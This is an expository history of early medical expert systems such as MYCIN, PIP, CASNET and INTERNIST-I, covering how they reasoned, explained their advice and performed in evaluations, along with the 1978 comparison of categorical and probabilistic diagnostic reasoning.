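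Another student on the project, William Clancey, tested how much the exact numbers affected the advice by rounding the certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. The list of suspected organisms sometimes changed, but the recommended drugs seldom did until only two or three levels were left between 0 and 1. Doyle (1983) reported in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* that most expert systems performed the same when their designers altered the numbers by less than 30%.

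MYCIN's policy on treatment explains part of this. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a UT Austin teaching note, points out that the program treated every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2, so organisms at 0.5 and 0.8 both had to be covered. Because one antibiotic often covers several organisms, Adams's ranking error would rarely change the prescription. The Stanford group accepted that they would have had reason to doubt the model if the program had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. The tests are good evidence that certainty factors were adequate for choosing antibiotics, but much weaker evidence that they could rank a general differential diagnosis.

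Some of the numbers also stood for more than the strength of evidence. One MYCIN rule suggested treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* and left out other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave the organism extra weight. The rule's single number combined the probability of an infection with the harm of missing it, which decision theory would keep separate, and a doctor reading the rule could not tell how much of the number was due to each.

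Doyle thought experts had good reason to be reluctant to give these numbers. An expert's answer could change with the day of the week or the wording of the question. A low factor such as 0.3 also usually meant that the expert knew of many exceptions to the rule. Doyle proposed listing the exceptions instead, so that a rule would apply unless one of them held. This takes more work at the start, but he expected that designers would otherwise do the same work later, as they corrected a program's mistakes.

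### WHY and HOW

The group added explanations gradually. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by the project, does not present them as a main focus of the original plan. It names SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through conversation, as the project's model of an interactive system. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued for explanations in general, expecting both experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain what it did.

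When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. If the question was whether the organism grew in chains, the program replied that it was trying to determine the organism's identity. It listed the conditions it had already established, that the organism was gram-positive and round, and then gave the rest of the rule, that growth in chains would be suggestive evidence of streptococcus. If the doctor typed WHY again, the program explained why it needed the organism's identity.

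MYCIN numbered the statements in its explanations. A doctor who typed HOW with one of the numbers saw how the program had established that statement, or how it would try to. The program might show a rule with its certainty factor, or report that the doctor had supplied the fact earlier. After the consultation, the doctor could ask questions in simple English, such as why the program had not considered a particular organism. MYCIN could then find the rules for that organism and report which condition had failed.

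These explanations were reliable accounts of the program's reasoning because it built them from the rules it had used. A language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. A specialist who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could trace it to a particular rule and correct that rule, so the explanations also helped the group find errors.

MYCIN's explanations did not show why a rule was true. Clancey found this when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he concluded that the rules left out structural, strategic and support knowledge. Support knowledge is the reason behind a rule. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, for example, but no record that the drug binds to calcium and stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when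 to break the rule, such as when no other drug will save the child's life.

The order of a rule's conditions could reflect a strategy that the rule did not state. In one of Clancey's examples, a rule for patients with bacterial meningitis checks that the patient is over 17, then that the patient is an alcoholic, before concluding that two particular bacteria are possible. Age has nothing to do with the medical link between alcoholism and those bacteria. The specialists put it first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The WHY command would list the age condition alongside the others, as though it were evidence of the same kind.

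Clancey's word "structural" refers to how concepts relate to each other, for instance that bacterial meningitis is one type of meningitis. Specialists use such a hierarchy to decide between broad groups before they consider particular organisms, but MYCIN's rules followed it only in how their conditions were arranged. Clancey later built NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts so that a program could explain both.

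MYCIN also could not at first explain its final choice of drugs, the part a doctor would care about most, though it could justify its diagnosis. The group had written the drug choice as ordinary program code because it did not fit well into rules. Clancey rewrote this part a few years later, and MYCIN could then justify the choice.

At MIT, William Swartout found a similar problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. The program reduced the dose if the patient's blood calcium was high, because high calcium and digitalis both make the heart muscle more likely to fire by itself, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. Its trace could show the reduction but not the reason, which only the people who had written the code knew. In work he published from 1981, Swartout had a second program write the advisor from a store of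 medical facts and general principles. It recorded how it derived each step, and could use that record to explain the link between calcium and the dose. This approach needed someone to set out the medical theory in full, and many of MYCIN's rules had no such theory behind them, only specialists' experience.

Certainty factors were hard to justify even to a specialist. Doyle complained that rule-based explanations "simply explain numbers with more numbers". A doctor could see that 0.56 came from 0.8 and 0.7, but could not learn from the program why the rule had 0.7 rather than 0.5.

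### The blinded evaluation

The group's first formal test, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the evaluators knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) addressed the first problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by hiding who had written each prescription.

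A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. They had to include one to three viral cases and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis. The researchers summarized each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summary. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same summaries and prescribed without a time limit, using any books they liked. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions for each case.

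Eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on treating meningitis then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist first chose a treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

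| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted it, out of 10 | Cases in which it missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
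| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally, which is unsurprising given the student's score. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases and clearly better than the student, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

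The specialists' own scores averaged only 55.5%. Experts at other hospitals rejected nearly half of the specialists' prescriptions, so comparing a program with only one expert would have revealed little. MYCIN failed to satisfy most evaluators in three cases, and each time it had prescribed penicillin alone where others wanted a different or additional drug. In one of these cases, four of the eight evaluators would also have prescribed penicillin alone.

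Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism were in a patient with tuberculous meningitis. One clue was that the patient had had headaches and other symptoms for a week before admission, and MYCIN checked for this every time. The doctors who had treated the ten patients also missed nothing, but they did so by giving two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

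The test showed less about ordinary practice than de Dombal's in Leeds, which included patients as they were admitted. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, since typical ones might not have tested the program or the specialists properly. They called the small number of cases their main limitation. They also ran MYCIN themselves, from a written summary. Nobody measured whether a busy doctor at a terminal would have entered the same facts, or whether patients would have done better.

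### What doctors asked for

In 1980 Randy Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give clinical advice (*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, 1981). Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not registered.

The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for such a program on a scale from -2 to 2. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42. Being portable and available at any time and place scored 1.14, common sense 0.75 and imitating a physician's way of thinking 0.64. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored -0.45, and never making an error in planning treatment -0.25. The doctors most strongly rejected having the program set the standard for acceptable practice, at -0.80.

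Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey supports this less firmly than they suggest. The doctors rated statements about imaginary programs, and none had to choose between an accurate program and one that explained itself. They did not call accuracy unimportant, but said that a program need not be perfect, as they would have said of a human consultant. More than half had signed up for a course taught by people who build such programs, and its organisers included the group that had already put explanations into MYCIN. But the ranking of the requirements is unlikely to be due to the course alone, since the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups of doctors.

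The survey found little sign that doctors feared for their jobs. They did not expect programs to change the need for specialists much or to waste doctors' time. They worried more about government control, higher costs and patients blaming the computer for bad treatment. Doctors in private practice were less positive than academics, and surgeons accepted fewer uses of computers than other specialists did. The course left doctors' expectations largely unchanged but raised their demands from an average of 0.44 to 0.72.

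### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

MYCIN could explain its advice and had matched specialists in a blinded test, but no hospital used it for routine care, largely for practical reasons. A session could take half an hour or more, and the doctor had to type in answers, many of which were already in the patient's notes or the laboratory's records. The program ran on a large shared research computer that most hospitals could not have afforded. Doctors could also phone a specialist instead.

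MYCIN also covered too few infections. It dealt with blood infections and meningitis, but hospital patients also get infections of the lungs, urinary tract and surgical wounds, so a doctor would have needed to know in advance that the program could handle the case. Specialists would have had to keep revising the rules as new drugs and resistant bacteria appeared, and nobody had taken on that job permanently. Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal questions and the effect on patients as still unresolved.

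Shortliffe's group applied these lessons to their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. They built it for one cancer clinic at Stanford and modelled its screens on the paper forms that doctors there filled in, so the program would get its data from work the doctors already had to do.

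## PIP, CASNET and INTERNIST-I, 1974 to 1982

Gorry and Kassirer tape-recorded experienced doctors questioning a simulated patient and found that they formed working hypotheses while they still knew very few facts. The psychologist Arthur Elstein and his colleagues saw the same habit and attributed it partly to the limits of memory. Choosing between a few possible diagnoses is manageable, but "What is wrong with this patient?" is too open a question to search. Unlike doctors, MYCIN started from a goal and worked backwards through its rules.

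Three programs of the 1970s imitated this behaviour. The Present Illness Program (PIP) came from MIT and Tufts, CASNET from Rutgers University, and INTERNIST-I from the University of Pittsburgh. They differed most in how they chose the hypotheses to compare.

### The Present Illness Program

Pauker, Gorry, Kassirer and the kidney specialist William Schwartz described PIP, the Present Illness Program, in 1976. The "present illness" is the part of a consultation in which the patient describes the current complaint. The program dealt mainly with patients who had oedema, swelling from excess fluid that can be caused by disease of the kidneys, heart, liver or veins.

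PIP stored each hypothesis as a frame, a record with a fixed set of headings. The frame for acute glomerulonephritis, a sudden inflammation of the kidney's filters, listed the findings a doctor would expect. It linked the disease to related conditions: streptococcal infection as a cause, salt retention and sudden high blood pressure as effects, and acute kidney failure as a complication. It also listed competing diagnoses and the findings that should suggest them. Long-standing high blood pressure, for example, suggested the chronic form of the disease.

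Some findings in a PIP frame were triggers, which made the frame an active hypothesis. Painless swelling of the face or around the eyes, for example, triggered acute glomerulonephritis, which the program then scored and asked questions about. Vague findings such as tiredness could support a hypothesis but could not trigger one, because they would have activated too many frames.

When a hypothesis became active, PIP made the hypotheses linked to it semi-active. Any finding expected under one of these, even a vague one, could then activate it. This imitated a doctor who is considering kidney inflammation and so pays more attention than usual to a recent sore throat.

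PIP could settle some hypotheses by categorical rules alone. In its frame for nephrotic syndrome, a condition in which the kidneys leak protein, massive swelling plus more than 5 grams of protein a day in the urine was enough to confirm the diagnosis. If the urine contained no protein, the program excluded the diagnosis.

Otherwise PIP calculated two scores and averaged them. The matching score measured how well the patient fitted the disease. The program added the weights of the findings that fitted, subtracted the weights of those that counted against the disease, and divided the result by the highest total the frame allowed. The binding score was the share of the reported findings that the disease explained. If a patient scored 3 of a possible 5 points and the disease explained four of five findings, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.8, and the average 0.7. PIP accepted a hypothesis when its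 average score passed a fixed threshold, and usually took its next question from the frame of the leading hypothesis.

PIP had trouble with patients who had several diseases. It treated all hypotheses as rivals unless a link connected them, as Szolovits and Pauker explain in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. If a patient had two unrelated diseases, the program could rank both near the top of its list, but nothing on the list indicated that the patient might have both.

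### CASNET and glaucoma

Casimir Kulikowski and Sholom Weiss at Rutgers built CASNET, short for causal-associational network, with the ophthalmologist Aran Safir. They had noticed that doctors were uneasy with purely mathematical programs, and they expected doctors to be reluctant to follow a colleague's personal reasoning. They thought doctors would more readily accept a model of how a disease develops, because doctors already explained illness in those terms.

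CASNET's developers chose glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that damage the optic nerve, usually with raised pressure in the eye. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982), in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation*, give several reasons. Specialists could explain most of what they saw by cause and effect. The disease stays almost entirely within one organ and has few major tests and treatments. It also often lasts for years, so the program could follow a patient from visit to visit.

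CASNET's network consisted of more than 100 states, which were abnormal conditions inside the eye. Each link between states had a strength that represented how often one caused the other. Raised pressure, for instance, usually causes cupping, a hollowing of the optic nerve where it leaves the eye. Cupping can lead to loss of part of the field of vision.

CASNET gave each state a status based on the patient's tests. Each result carried a confidence for or against a state, and when several results bore on the same state, the program kept only the strongest instead of adding them up. A state was confirmed above one threshold, denied below another, and undetermined in between. Keeping only the strongest result avoided counting overlapping tests twice, but it also discarded evidence from independent tests.

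CASNET also gave each state a weight derived from its neighbours in the network. Suppose tests have confirmed raised pressure, raised pressure causes cupping with a strength of 0.8, and cupping causes loss of vision with a strength of 0.7. Before anybody has examined the nerve or the field of vision, cupping has a weight of 0.8 and loss of vision has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The program used these weights to choose the next test, but even a high weight did not confirm a state.

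To make a diagnosis, CASNET looked for a path through its network that ran from a starting cause through confirmed states without passing through a denied one. The starting cause identified the type of glaucoma, and the last confirmed state on the path showed how far the disease had progressed. CASNET then used tables to match these patterns of states to diagnoses and treatments.

At a glaucoma symposium in 1976, the chairman, Douglas Anderson, presented the case of an 87-year-old man with two days of pain and blurred vision in the right eye. The pressure was 33 mm Hg in that eye and 11 in the other. The angle through which fluid drains was closed in the right eye and open in the left. Such a difference between the eyes suggests ciliary block, a less common mechanism in which the lens moves forward. Anderson had expected CASNET to miss this, but it diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma and listed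 ciliary block as a possibility.

Its treatment advice was weaker. It correctly recommended iridectomy, an operation that makes an opening in the iris, but also recommended miotics, drops that narrow the pupil and can cause ciliary block. Kulikowski and Weiss then added a conditional recommendation to use the opposite kind of drops if ciliary block was present.

In almost all the symposium's cases, CASNET's alternatives included the panel's main interpretation, a fairly easy test because a program that lists several possibilities has several chances to match. Ophthalmologists at the meeting could try the program on their own difficult cases. Of the 44 who rated its competence, 25% called it expert, 52% very competent, 18% acceptable and 5% inadequate. These raters had chosen to try an exhibit, and they gave opinions instead of checking diagnoses against outcomes. The specialists who helped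 build the program put its rate of reasonable judgments on difficult cases at about 75%.

A 1978 test in Japan is more informative because the cases came from a doctor outside the project. CASNET substantially agreed with him in 11 of 12 complex cases. It disagreed on a patient with Harada's disease, which causes a form of glaucoma characteristic of Japan. Both "inadequate" ratings at the American meeting had also involved patients with diseases other than glaucoma that the model did not include.

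CASNET could justify its advice better than MYCIN in one respect, because its links recorded how one abnormality led to another, which MYCIN's rules mostly left out. It could also print quotations from the medical literature that supported its recommendations. It gave its conclusions in words such as "possible" and did not show the numbers behind them. This approach required a disease with a well-understood mechanism, and in much of medicine the mechanisms were not well understood.

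### INTERNIST-I's disease profiles

INTERNIST-I was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh, wanted to put his diagnostic skill into a computer, and the computer scientist Harry Pople studied how he reasoned. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople's first programs tried to copy his method, so some people nicknamed the project "Jack in the box". The team first demonstrated the program in 1974.

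Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, estimated that the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build. It contained more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and covered perhaps 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Myers and his students studied one disease at a time, read the literature, consulted specialists and wrote a profile of the findings that doctors had reported in patients with that disease.

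Each finding in a disease profile had two numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. A score of 0 meant the finding was too common to help, 3 meant the disease was its most common cause, and 5 meant it occurred only in that disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding, from rarely to essentially always. A third number, import, depended only on the finding. It ran from 1 for a finding a doctor could easily disregard to 5 for one that one of the final diagnoses had to explain.

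Frequency is close to the probability of a finding given a disease, and evoking strength is more like a posterior probability based on one finding. But the team mostly had no statistics to base these numbers on, and Miller and colleagues describe them as shorthand for judgment.

### Scoring a disease

INTERNIST-I converted each number into points. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it explained. It lost points for each expected finding the patient lacked and each finding it could not explain.

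| Value | Evoking strength, for a finding explained | Frequency, for an expected finding that is absent | Import, for a finding left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, shows how this worked. Suppose a patient has a history of chronic alcoholism, tenderness below the right ribs, bilirubin (a yellow bile pigment) in the urine, and jaundice. The first three each have an evoking strength of 2 and jaundice has 1, so the disease scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 4 = 34 points. The patient has no fever, though most patients with the disease do. Fever has a frequency of 4, so its absence subtracts 15 points. The patient also has a swollen joint, which is not in the profile. If its import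 is 3, it subtracts another 10, and the final score is 9.

A fever would add only one point, because fever has so many causes that its evoking strength is 0. The absence of fever is much stronger evidence against the disease than its presence is for it, and a single weight for each finding could not have expressed this difference.

The example also contains double counting. Jaundice and bilirubin in the urine often result from the same fault in handling bile pigment, yet together they supply 14 of the 34 points. Miller and colleagues used a nearly identical pair, bilirubin in the blood and in the urine, to show how the program favoured the most common explanation of a set of findings too strongly. Szolovits and Pauker later described the scores as somewhat like logarithms of odds, so that adding points was roughly like multiplying likelihood ratios.

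### Which diseases compete?

A scored list of hundreds of diseases mixes competing diagnoses with diseases that a patient could have together. The program's designers had hoped to sort them with a hierarchy. Acute viral hepatitis, for example, came under infections of liver cells, then diffuse disease of liver tissue, and so on up to diseases of the liver and bile system. But the hierarchy allowed each disease only one place, while glandular fever infects both liver cells and lymph nodes, and alcoholic hepatitis can look like a blockage of bile in one patient and widespread death of liver cells in another.

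The team therefore had the program group diseases anew for each patient, using a partitioning rule. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them explains alone. Otherwise they are complementary, and the patient may have both.

Suppose the patient above is left with four findings to explain: jaundice, bilirubin in the urine, a tender liver and a swollen joint. Disease A explains the first three, and disease B explains only the jaundice and the bilirubin. Adding B to A explains nothing new, so they compete. Gout explains only the swollen joint. Gout and A together explain all four findings, so the program sets gout aside for later, even if its score is higher than B's.

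INTERNIST-I took the top-scoring disease and its competitors as the current problem. It accepted the top disease if that disease had no competitors or led the nearest one by at least 90 points. A finding that proves a disease was worth 80 points, so the required lead was slightly more than the value of one such finding. The size of the score did not matter, and a disease with 9 points could win if its nearest competitor had -81.

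When the leading disease was not far enough ahead, the program chose its questions according to how close the competitors were. If the lead was 46 to 89 points, it asked about findings that would strongly suggest the leader. If two to four diseases were within 45 points, it asked questions that would separate them. If there were five or more, it asked about findings that usually occur in those diseases, so that negative answers could eliminate some. It asked about history and examination before expensive or dangerous tests, even if a biopsy would have settled the diagnosis sooner.

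Once it had accepted a disease, the program removed every finding that the disease could explain and started again with the rest. Diseases linked to the accepted one got a bonus. A diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, added 40 points to the score for hepatic encephalopathy, in which a failing liver disturbs the brain.

Miller and colleagues published an INTERNIST-I consultation on a woman over 55 whose case the *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed in 1969. The user entered 50 findings that she had and 15 that she lacked. The program narrowed the main problem to two chronic liver diseases, asked a few questions about her skin, blood and kidneys, and diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. From the remaining findings, it then diagnosed fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy. At each stage it listed the findings it was considering and those it was disregarding, so a doctor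 could see what the leading diagnosis did not explain.

H. Sherman, a master's student at MIT, compared INTERNIST's method with PIP's on 35 cases of birth defects. He wrote his own versions of both and gave them the same medical knowledge. The INTERNIST version reached the correct diagnosis in 34 cases and no diagnosis in the other. The PIP version was correct in 30, reached no diagnosis in four, and accepted a wrong one in two, including one case where it also accepted the right one. In three of the four cases without a diagnosis, it was pursuing the right hypothesis, but stray or missing findings kept the score below the fixed threshold. The differences were not statistically significant, but the cases show how a threshold based on the lead over competing hypotheses can help when a patient's findings are incomplete or misleading.

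### Diagnosis as an ill-structured problem

Pople thought doctors had ignored earlier programs because of the work of choosing which diseases to compare. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) borrowed the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence. A well-structured problem has a defined set of possible answers and a test for the right one, while an ill-structured problem has neither at the start. Simon's example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The architect must first break the task into smaller ones that familiar methods can solve, such as choosing a heating system.

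Doctors turn a confusing illness into a question with a short list of answers, much as an architect adds constraints to a design problem. The architect still gets an acceptable house if a constraint is arbitrary, but a doctor who settles on the wrong list may never ask the question that would have led to the right disease.

The list also determines what the evidence means. Many healthy people carry the hepatitis B virus, so a positive blood test for it is weak evidence by itself. But when a doctor is choosing among types of liver inflammation in a patient with serious liver disease, the same result may be decisive. A good list also lets the doctor diagnose by elimination, which may spare the patient a dangerous test.

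Pople called most diagnostic programs "degenerate" cases of this process, because the user had to supply the list of possible diseases. He argued that a doctor who already knows that a patient has one of seven diseases seldom needs a consultant. MYCIN and PIP generated their own hypotheses, but they judged each one separately as present or absent, so they could not diagnose by elimination.

Pople's explanation does not fit every program. Doctors at eight centres regularly used the Leeds program for abdominal pain, although its list of possible diagnoses was fixed. The complaint itself supplied a reasonable list, and the doctors were often junior. Pople's argument is stronger for the puzzling patients a general consultant would see, the kind he wanted INTERNIST-I to help with.

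### The 1982 test

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these teaching cases, an expert called the discussant reasons towards a diagnosis that a pathologist then reveals. The team chose 1969 because it had never run that year's cases through the program, and it did not alter the knowledge base during the test. It entered only the findings that the discussant had been given.

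The team used the 19 of 42 reviewed cases in which the knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. These 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. A definitive diagnosis stated that the patient had the disease, and a tentative one put the disease first on a list that was left unresolved.

| | INTERNIST-I | Treating clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
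| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

Counting both kinds of correct diagnosis, the program found 25 of the 43, or 58%. This was close to the 65% found by the hospital's clinicians but well below the discussants' 81%. The program made seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed. It was also more cautious than the discussants, making five wrong definitive diagnoses to their eleven.

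Dropping 23 cases favoured the program. The team dropped them because the program could not diagnose a disease missing from its knowledge base, but a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know whether the disease is there. The scoring was strict, however, because a tentative diagnosis counted only if it was first on the list. A correct disease in third place might well have helped a doctor, and later tests on CPC cases often give credit for such answers.

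The pathologist's findings gave this test a firmer standard than the MYCIN evaluation, in which experts often rejected each other's prescriptions. But CPC cases don't represent ordinary patients, because editors choose difficult ones. Miller and colleagues said that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use, and concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for such use.

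### Why it failed

The most frequent fault, attributing a finding to the wrong disease, occurred six times. Once INTERNIST-I accepted a disease, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained. In one case it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can contribute to encephalopathy, so it needed its own explanation, but the profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects, and the program never looked for one. It also could not withdraw an accepted diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

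A similar fault affected findings that depend on an intermediate condition. Portal hypertension, high pressure in the veins leading to the liver, can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has produced swollen veins in the gullet. The profile listed the vomiting and the swollen veins separately, so the program could attribute the bleeding to portal hypertension in a patient whose gullet was normal.

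INTERNIST-I also had no representation of time or anatomy. It combined all the findings into one list, whether they had appeared last week or ten years ago. In one case, a mass was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program could not determine whether it came from the pancreas or the liver. It wrongly diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. In two cases it got the severity of an abnormality wrong.

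INTERNIST-I worked on one problem at a time, which caused trouble when one disease affected several organs. Pople described a patient with leptospirosis, an infection people can catch from animals, who had a fever and signs of liver and kidney disease and had recently been near small wild animals. He expected most experienced doctors to connect these findings from the start. INTERNIST-I considered partial explanations first. It usually reached the right question, but only after doctors had gone through the wrong ones.

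Pople planned a successor, CADUCEUS, which would restore the detail that the profiles left out. A network of causes would connect diseases to findings through intermediate conditions, and a disease could belong to several categories at once. Pople had tried an elaborate causal network before INTERNIST-I and found the computation too slow. He calculated that ten abnormalities could have about ten million combinations of explanations, and twenty could have more than a trillion. CADUCEUS would therefore follow the most promising combinations and keep the others in reserve.

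Doctors who had used INTERNIST-I on real patients told Pople that they needed to know why the program interpreted the case as it did and what prompted its questions. They also wanted to know that it had considered their own view. He proposed letting doctors enter a diagnosis for the program to criticise. The knowledge base outlasted the program. Miller and Myers used it in QMR, a reference and diagnostic program for doctors' own computers, and other researchers rebuilt it as a Bayesian network in *Probabilistic diagnosis using a reformulation of the INTERNIST 1 QMR knowledge base*.

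## The 1978 comparison of categorical and probabilistic reasoning

By 1978, four well-known programs reasoned about patients in different ways, and it was hard to tell which differences mattered. Szolovits and Pauker, who had both worked on PIP, compared it with INTERNIST-I, CASNET and MYCIN in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis* (1978). Their model of categorical reasoning was the flow chart, and their model of probabilistic reasoning was decision analysis, which weighs the probability and value of each outcome. They concluded that none of the four programs yet reasoned like an expert, and that a program that did would have to combine the two methods.

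### Rules first, then weights

They argue that most medical decisions are routine and that doctors make them by rule. A rule such as giving sodium to a patient with very low blood sodium depends on few facts, so a doctor can easily tell whether it applies and what to do. In hard cases the findings conflict or fit several diseases, and the doctor has to weigh them.

Szolovits and Pauker thought probabilistic reasoning was safe only in a small domain. A program that accounted for every dependence between findings would need a vast number of probabilities, and one that assumed no dependence would be wrong. In a small domain, a program can avoid both problems. With three diseases and three tests, a program that accounts for dependence but ignores the order of the tests needs only 78 probabilities, which a specialist could supply in an afternoon.

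The domain therefore has to be made small, and Szolovits and Pauker proposed doing this with categorical reasoning. Rules would identify and narrow the problem, and probabilities would then be used to compare the few remaining hypotheses and help choose a treatment. Fieschi and Gouvernet trace the idea to Ledley and Lusted, whose 1959 plan also applied logic before probability. But Ledley and Lusted used logic only to rule out diseases the patient could not have, while Szolovits and Pauker wanted rules that would also set aside diseases not yet worth considering, as a doctor does.

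This makes the first step risky. If the rules fail to raise a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, the program will miss the disease in those patients, however well it weighs the hypotheses it does consider. The design works only if the rules rarely leave out the right disease, or if the program can go back and consider other diseases when the evidence fits badly.

### The four programs compared

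All four programs already mixed the two methods, though they divided the work differently.

| Program | Categorical step | Scored step |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | Trigger findings activate a hypothesis, and some rules confirm or exclude it outright | Two averaged scores rank the active hypotheses |
| INTERNIST-I | The partitioning rule decides which diseases compete, and an accepted disease removes the findings it explains | Points for and against each disease rank the list |
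| CASNET | A path through confirmed states, with no denied state on it, gives the diagnosis | Confidences set the status of each state, and weights help to choose the next test |
| MYCIN | Backward chaining selects the rules, and each rule applies only if all its conditions hold | Certainty factors measure the support for each organism |

Szolovits and Pauker concluded that PIP chooses its hypotheses categorically and evaluates them largely probabilistically. Each program also turned its scores into yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off, such as MYCIN's 0.2 or INTERNIST-I's lead of 90 points. In 1993, Szolovits and Pauker recalled that their analysis had suggested other combinations of categorical and probabilistic methods would work equally well. Sherman's comparison of PIP and INTERNIST-I on birth defects is at least consistent with that, since it found no significant difference between them.

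Szolovits and Pauker also listed faults that the programs shared to different degrees, including the lack of a good rule for when to stop. PIP and INTERNIST-I accepted a diagnosis when its score or its lead over the alternatives was large enough, whether or not another test could change the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, published two years later in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, provide a better criterion because they depend on the risks of the test and the treatment. They also turn a probability into a definite action, so the probabilistic reasoning ends in a categorical step.

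Another fault was that the focus of the questions shifted. When a program bases its questions on the leading hypothesis and two hypotheses are almost level, one negative answer can put the other hypothesis ahead, so that the next question is about a different organ. Another answer may switch the focus back. A doctor using the program cannot follow the line of questioning and may suspect that it has no underlying logic.

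The programs asked their questions either in a rigid order or in no order. Doctors usually ask everything about a pain before they move on, partly because patients find it easier to answer that way. MYCIN, by contrast, asked for a fact whenever a rule needed it.

The last fault was that the programs' conclusions did not distinguish, in the 1978 paper's terms, "A caused B" from "A and B" or "A or B". For example, a program might put heart failure and liver disease near the top of its list. Heart failure can damage the liver, and if it caused the liver disease, the doctor should mainly treat the heart. If the patient has both diseases independently, each needs treatment. If the patient has only one of them and the program can't determine which, the doctor needs another test. CASNET did record causes, but only within glaucoma.

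### Feinstein's objection

Alvan Feinstein, a physician and epidemiologist at Yale, thought doctors should not reason by Bayes' rule at all. He was writing after studies had shown how much doctors' observations varied. According to Armstrong's *From Clues to Algorithms in Clinical Reasoning*, these studies damaged medicine's faith in intuition. Feinstein also wanted doctors to make their reasoning explicit, but as a sequence of steps.

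Feinstein (1974), in *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning III. The Construction of Clinical Algorithms*, objected that Bayesian methods ignore the decisions a doctor makes on the way to a diagnosis. A doctor might trace breathlessness to fluid in the lungs, the fluid to a failing heart, and the heart failure to a damaged valve. Each step identifies a problem that explains the one before it. A Bayesian program goes straight from the findings to the name of a disease. Feinstein complained that such a result does not "demonstrate the disease, or explain what has happened".

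His own examples were flow charts. In one, for sugar in the urine, the first step is to find out whether the sugar is glucose. If it is, the next step is to check whether the blood sugar is raised after fasting. A raised level would mean diabetes, and otherwise the next step is a glucose tolerance test. Each result settles a question, and the reason for the next test is clear.

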